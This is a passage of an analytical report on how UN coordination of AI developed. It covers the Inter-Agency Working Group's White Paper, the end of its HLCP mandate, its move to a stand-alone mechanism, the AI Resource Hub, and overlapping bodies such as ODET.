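The UN AI Advisory Body drew a less favourable conclusion from much of the same evidence. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), found that coordination was "also lacking within the United Nations system". The report used the inventory from a February draft of the White Paper, in which it counted 27 field-specific instruments that might apply to AI, 23 of them binding, and 29 documents specifically about AI, none of them binding.

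The Advisory Body took this collection as evidence that UN entities had responded to AI ad hoc and "without an overarching strategy". It warned of overlaps and incompatible rules. No entity covered AI as a whole, and each dealt mainly with ministries in its own field: UNESCO with education and culture, ITU with telecommunications, and the ILO with labour. The Advisory Body proposed a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, close to the Secretary-General, to act as the "glue" between its new initiatives and to work with existing institutions.

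HLCP had approved the White Paper months earlier, so the text contains no direct reply, but its analysis suggests a good one. Guidance on AI in medicine should differ from guidance on AI in policing, and the number of documents does not prove that any of them conflict. The UN AI Advisory Body itself accepted that "with proper orchestration" the UN's separate efforts could be an efficient way to govern AI in particular fields. It also reported feedback from its consultations that the case for international bodies to monitor and enforce AI rules had not yet been made. This feedback supports the working group's caution about inspection.

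This reply addresses the criticism that variety is a fault in itself, but not the criticism that coordination was weak. The working group largely conceded the latter when it called stronger coordination mechanisms "essential", a recommendation that HLCP members widely supported. The disagreement was about who should coordinate. An office near the Secretary-General would have had more political weight than a working group, and probably more staff time, but it would still have depended on the consent of ITU and UNESCO.

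### What became of the recommendations

At its March 2024 session in New York, HLCP approved the White Paper subject to final comments, and CEB endorsed it later that spring. The paper makes six general recommendations, including that the UN base its AI work on international law, match safeguards to the type of system, and connect AI governance with data governance. It also makes nine more specific recommendations on next steps for UN entities.

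The recommendation that entities adopt or update internal AI policies had the clearest result, HLCM's model policy. The Copenhagen session had requested both the White Paper and the model policy, so the White Paper supported the task force's work on the policy but did not start it.

The working group also wanted the UN to present its instruments to governments as a single "toolbox", an idea that HLCP members liked. The AI Resource Hub, an online catalogue of UN work on AI, comes closest to this. The working group recommended strengthening existing expert networks to build scientific consensus. Member states went further and created a new Scientific Panel on AI, along with a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, much as the Advisory Body had proposed.

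Progress on expertise is harder to judge. The working group urged UN entities to hire their own AI specialists and admitted that they would have to compete with industry for them. The UN Chief Executives Board reported that HLCM's task force was still warning against silos in November 2024. The working group also recommended "sandboxes", controlled settings where governments and other partners could develop and test ways of assessing AI risks. The World Food Programme was already building a sandbox for its own AI projects, but the Board lists no system-wide sandbox among its AI documents.

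HLCP had also asked the working group to propose ways to improve coordination, for discussion at its next session. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its forty-eighth session* (2024) places that session in Madrid on 7 and 8 October, less than three weeks after the Advisory Body published its criticism. The Board's overview page names only the Principles and the White Paper as the working group's major outputs and does not list a separate coordination plan.

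The white paper appears under several dates because the UN published it more than once, and there is no sign of a second paper. The UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI issued an unedited version dated 16 April 2024, when HLCP gave its final approval after a consultation across the UN system. Another unedited version is dated 2 May. The official edition followed on 9 August, and the UN reissued it on 24 October for technical reasons. At least one recommendation became firmer between April and August, changing from an "ecosystem" of functions that "could" deliver effective AI governance to one that "should".

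## The end of the mandate and the body that continues

### Twelve more months

HLCP created the working group as a temporary body. When the committee met in Madrid in October 2024, the group's future was uncertain because member states had just adopted the Global Digital Compact. The Compact provided for a new office to help coordinate the UN system's digital work, and the Secretary-General was leading the follow-up outside HLCP.

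The co-chairs, Ramos and Lamanauskas, proposed a year of transitional work, including joint capacity building, closer links with other coordinating bodies and the "toolbox" that the White Paper had recommended. According to the UN Chief Executives Board, HLCP members agreed to the 12 months but wanted a shorter list of tasks. They thought the group should concentrate on making UN policy consistent and leave operational work and dealings with member states to bodies with a mandate for them. They also asked how the group would relate to the new office. The co-chairs revised the proposal, and HLCP approved it in March 2025.

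HLCP had closed its groups on data governance and future generations in Madrid because they had finished their tasks. At the next session, in the first half of 2025, HLCP's chair told members that the AI working group's mandate would not run beyond October. The chair was following guidance from the Secretary-General, who chairs the UN Chief Executives Board. The Board's stated reasons are that HLCP's subsidiary bodies are time-bound and that they exist for coordination inside the UN system.

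The first reason is procedural and, after five years, was hard to dispute. The second is more substantive, because governments were then negotiating two new UN processes on AI that would need support from across the system, and helping to run them goes beyond internal coordination. The new office may also have made a group under HLCP look less necessary, but HLCP did not give that as a reason. Members did not criticise the group's work, and they praised it at the group's last appearance.

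### Resolution 79/325 and the decision in Vienna

On 26 August 2025, five weeks before that last appearance, the General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), asks the Secretary-General to arrange staff support for both by drawing on capacities across the UN system, "including those of the Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence".

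ITU often, and fairly, cites this sentence as recognition of the group, but it did not give the group a new mandate, extend its existence or provide any money. The request is addressed to the Secretary-General, who has to meet it "within existing resources and mandates". The request did give the co-chairs a good argument for keeping the group going in some form, since the Secretary-General could draw on the group only if it still existed.

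At HLCP's meeting in Vienna on 2 and 3 October 2025, Lamanauskas and Kendrick presented the final report and proposed that the group become a stand-alone mechanism outside HLCP, with new governance arrangements and terms of reference. Members agreed that the mandate under HLCP should end and that the UN still needed system-wide coordination on AI. The UN Chief Executives Board reports that the proposal "found strong support", and members showed considerable interest in helping to set up the new arrangement.

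In its formal conclusion, HLCP only took note of the final report and ended the mandate, without mentioning a successor. It therefore welcomed the stand-alone mechanism but did not create it. This was not an unusual way for HLCP to end its work. At the same session, members heard that the UN Office on Drugs and Crime would lead a coordination mechanism on organised crime, also outside HLCP, to carry out what an HLCP task team had drafted.

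### Two official accounts

The UN Chief Executives Board now lists the group with the dates "2020-2025" and describes its reporting line in the past tense, which on its own would suggest that the group had dissolved. ITU's page describes the group as "entering its sixth year" and as having "transitioned into a stable institutional coordination mechanism", with ITU and UNESCO as its supporting secretariat. Someone who read only that page might not realise that anything had ended.

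Both accounts are accurate because they describe different things. CEB's dates refer to the mandate, which HLCP gave and later ended. ITU describes a network of officials that kept its name and its two lead agencies. *Collaboration with the United Nations system* (2026), ITU's report to its Council, states both that HLCP concluded the mandate and that the group has "since transitioned".

Still, "transitioned" understates the change. The working group could send its texts through HLCP to CEB, but the stand-alone mechanism has no known reporting line to either. To revise the Principles, for example, it would first have to persuade HLCP or HLCM to take up the draft. Otherwise the new text would carry only the authority of the entities that adopted it. The change does not affect the standing of the existing Principles and the White Paper, because CEB endorsed the texts themselves.

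The group's name has changed less than the authority behind it. CEB has added "HLCP" to the former group's name, while ITU uses the old name for the present group. ITU calls itself and UNESCO "Co-Chairs and supporting secretariat". "Stable" presumably means that the mechanism has no expiry date. In practice, its stability depends on ITU's and UNESCO's willingness to provide staff. In October 2024 they promised dedicated resources for the working group and invited other entities to contribute, but no budget for the stand-alone mechanism is publicly known.

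In Vienna, the co-chairs promised to consult members about terms of reference and working methods. As of December 2026, no new terms of reference, list of members or records of meetings in 2026 appear to be public. ITU's membership figures vary. ITU (2025) reported "almost 50" entities in November 2025. In March 2026, ITU put the number at over 60, and its April report to the Council gave "over 40" for the group as it had been under HLCP. The mechanism may have grown, or ITU's departments may count differently. Without a list, outsiders cannot tell which entities take part or whether any left when the mandate ended.

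### A new task from the General Assembly

On 17 December 2025, ten weeks after HLCP ended the mandate, the General Assembly named the group in resolution 80/173 and gave it a task. The resolution, *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*, reviews progress since the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN summit on digital development held two decades earlier. It calls on the group to map the UN's capacity-building work on AI, find the gaps and address them. It suggests research programmes and a fellowship for government officials, among other means. The group was to report to the first Global Dialogue in July 2026.

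This is a much larger job than exchanging information among UN staff, and it is the kind of operational work for governments that HLCP members had wanted the group to leave to others. Leaving HLCP removed that objection, but the resolution requires the group to use existing UN capacities and provides no new funds. A fellowship needs money for travel, teaching and staff, so the mechanism would have to find a donor or persuade a member entity to pay.

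CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, reports in *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* that some governments saw the task as important for building AI skills, while others feared it would duplicate existing work. The mapping could have addressed that concern if it came first and showed what already existed.

It is unclear whether the group reported in July as the Assembly had asked. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Dialogue does not mention such a report, but it is only a summary. It does say that the Secretary-General announced a UN-supported network for AI capacity building at the Dialogue, which covers some of the same topics.

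### The AI Resource Hub

The mechanism's most visible product is the UN AI Resource Hub, a public website that lists the UN system's AI projects. It grew out of the work plan that HLCP requested in October 2024, which called for an AI toolbox and a common online platform with standard categories. The UN Development Programme, ITU and UNESCO built the site, and ITU hosts it.

ITU's *UN working group launches new AI resource hub* (2025) dates the hub's launch to 15 December 2025. Visitors can search the hub by sector, region or theme. Its entries cover a World Food Programme tool that maps the risk of vitamin and mineral deficiencies and a pilot study that uses satellite images to monitor mining sites in South Africa and Lesotho. The hub also links to specialised collections, such as the International Labour Organization's observatory on AI and work. Its developers plan to add a generative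 AI interface to help people navigate it.

The Hub developed from ITU's yearly inventory, *United Nations Activities on AI*. ITU sometimes dates the inventory's totals of 406 and 729 projects by year of publication (2024 and 2025) and sometimes by the year the projects cover (2023 and 2024). The annual report lists projects as of one date, whereas UN staff can add to and update the Hub throughout the year. According to ITU, the Hub had over 700 entries while ITU and its partners were preparing it, over 750 at launch and over 800 by the end of March 2026.

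Some of the 80 per cent rise in one year probably comes from new UN projects, but entities may also have become better at reporting existing ones. The total doesn't measure quality, since a small pilot and a tool that thousands of people use each count as one project. The UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI's *UN AI Resource Hub* (2025) invites UN staff to submit their own activities, and it describes no independent check on whether a project works or follows the Principles.

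A longer list also doesn't show that entities have stopped duplicating one another's work. If five agencies each build a chatbot for questions about staff rules, the Hub gains five entries, but a shared chatbot would add only one, so reducing duplication could make the total fall. Better evidence would be the number of times an official reused a project found on the Hub, or cancelled a purchase because another entity already had the tool. No such figures seem to be public. UN entities do share some work. ITU, for example, is working with 13 of them on a single chatbot for personnel policies, but it does not credit the Hub with bringing them together.

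ITU's experience suggests that a list of AI activities could lead to a review of which ones to continue. In 2025, the agency made an inventory of more than 100 of its AI activities, assessed them for priority, risk, funding and potential to grow, and considered which to expand, maintain or close. ITU could do this because its management controls the activities. The stand-alone mechanism can identify overlap between two entities' work but cannot make either of them stop.

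### Support for the Panel and the Dialogue

The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years and assess existing research on AI. UN employees cannot be members, so officials in the stand-alone mechanism can support the Panel's work but not take part in its judgements. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue covers military AI.

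The Dialogue does not negotiate rules. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), an earlier draft of resolution 79/325 would have had governments negotiate a declaration. The final text only asks the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to consult governments on "common understandings".

A joint secretariat serves both processes. Its members are ITU, UNESCO, the Secretary-General's executive office and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), the new office envisaged in the Compact. ODET coordinates the secretariat's work for the Panel, and ITU and UNESCO coordinated its work for the first Dialogue. The stand-alone mechanism is not a member, although its co-chairs make up half of the secretariat. The secretariat organises the meetings and can reach the other UN entities through the mechanism.

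ITU mentions two occasions on which the secretariat used that channel. The secretariat consulted the UN system through the mechanism on the Dialogue's programme, alongside separate consultations with governments and other groups. ITU also used it for "system-wide coordination" while the UN was setting up the Panel. It is unclear what the entities contributed or whether it changed anything. In ITU's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), Doreen Bogdan-Martin told the opening session that ITU and UNESCO had coordinated the joint secretariat and, separately, that ITU "continues to mobilize UN-wide expertise" through the group. This is good evidence that the mechanism was still active in July 2026.

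The first Dialogue drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries to Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 1,500 written submissions had been made beforehand. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most others put safety first. A week earlier, the Panel, under Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, had published a preliminary report warning that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. The meeting ended with a co-chairs' summary that governments did not negotiate. The turnout shows that the joint secretariat could organise a large conference, but it is weak evidence about the stand-alone mechanism, which contributed one of many consultations.

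### Who else coordinates

The stand-alone mechanism works alongside several other coordinating bodies:

- ODET, which grew out of the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy in January 2025, supports the follow-up to the Global Digital Compact and helps coordinate digital work across the UN.
- The Working Group on Digital Technologies, which ITU and ODET co-chair, also deals with the Compact. ITU, ODET and UNESCO lead its AI subgroup.
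- The United Nations Group on the Information Society has 31 members and 17 observers, and follows up the World Summit. ITU is its permanent secretariat.
- The UN International Computing Centre (UNICC), which provides shared computing services, launched an "AI Hub" in July 2025. UNICC's *A New Artificial Intelligence Hub to Accelerate AI Deployment Across the UN* (2025) describes a sandbox where entities can test AI tools and an academy that trains their staff.

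Their formal roles overlap, and all three can claim a part in coordinating AI. In resolution 80/173 alone, the General Assembly gave the AI group its mapping task, noted ODET's role in system-wide digital coordination, and called the Group on the Information Society "the" inter-agency mechanism for consistent policy on digital matters, which include AI.

The number of catalogues has grown too. The UN Digital Cooperation Portal went live on 4 December 2025, according to UNRIC (2025), the UN's regional information centre in Brussels. That was 11 days before the AI Resource Hub. Digital Watch's *Advancing global digital cooperation and AI innovation across the UN system* explains that the portal also accepts projects from governments, companies and civil society, and covers the Compact as a whole. Its purpose is therefore different, but a UN entity with an AI project for developing countries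 could reasonably enter it in both. In May 2026 the UN opened a third site, the AI Dialogue Partnerships Hub, which displayed more than 350 commitments and initiatives.

These overlaps are the best argument for a single lead. A ministry seeking help with AI should not need to know the history of the Compact and the World Summit to work out whom to ask. Small UN entities cannot easily send staff to every group, and budget cuts have made this harder. The Secretary-General's UN80 reform programme includes a review of global coordination bodies for similar reasons. A lead in the Secretariat, as the High-level Advisory Body had wanted, would also have less of a stake in any one agency's projects than ITU or UNESCO.

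ODET is the obvious candidate for lead office. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, by Camelli and de Mooij of New York University (2026), already describes it as the "central hub" for coordinating the UN's digital policy, including AI governance. The paper also points out that the UN allocated no new money from its regular budget to the Dialogue. A lead office without money would still have to borrow staff and expertise from agencies it could not give orders to.

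ITU argues that the UN should use what it already has. It leads a UN80 project with the UN Development Programme to lend agency specialists to UN country teams. In its report to the Council, ITU says this could prevent "duplicative mandates within the Secretariat". The argument has merit, since an expert on telecommunications standards is more useful at ITU than in a general coordination office. But it also protects ITU's own position, and ITU does not explain why the UN needs several inter-agency groups on overlapping subjects.

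The groups have dealt with part of the problem themselves. ITU reported in December 2025 that the AI subgroup of the Working Group on Digital Technologies and the IAWG-AI regularly hold joint meetings, which spares officials from having the same discussion twice. ITU also holds a leading position in nearly every body on the list, and Lamanauskas chairs UNICC's management committee. This makes contradictions between the groups less likely, but it also makes much of the UN's coordination on AI dependent on one agency with a large AI programme of its own.

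A single lead makes more sense for keeping a public inventory and serving as a contact point for governments than for advising on particular fields, which should stay with the specialised agencies. Having one inventory and one contact point would save work without taking decisions away from any agency. Camelli and de Mooij suggest that the Dialogue produce a paper comparing coordination by a council, an inter-agency mechanism and an observatory. Governments can choose a model when the General Assembly reviews the Compact at the session that opens in September 2027, and may also decide then whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms.
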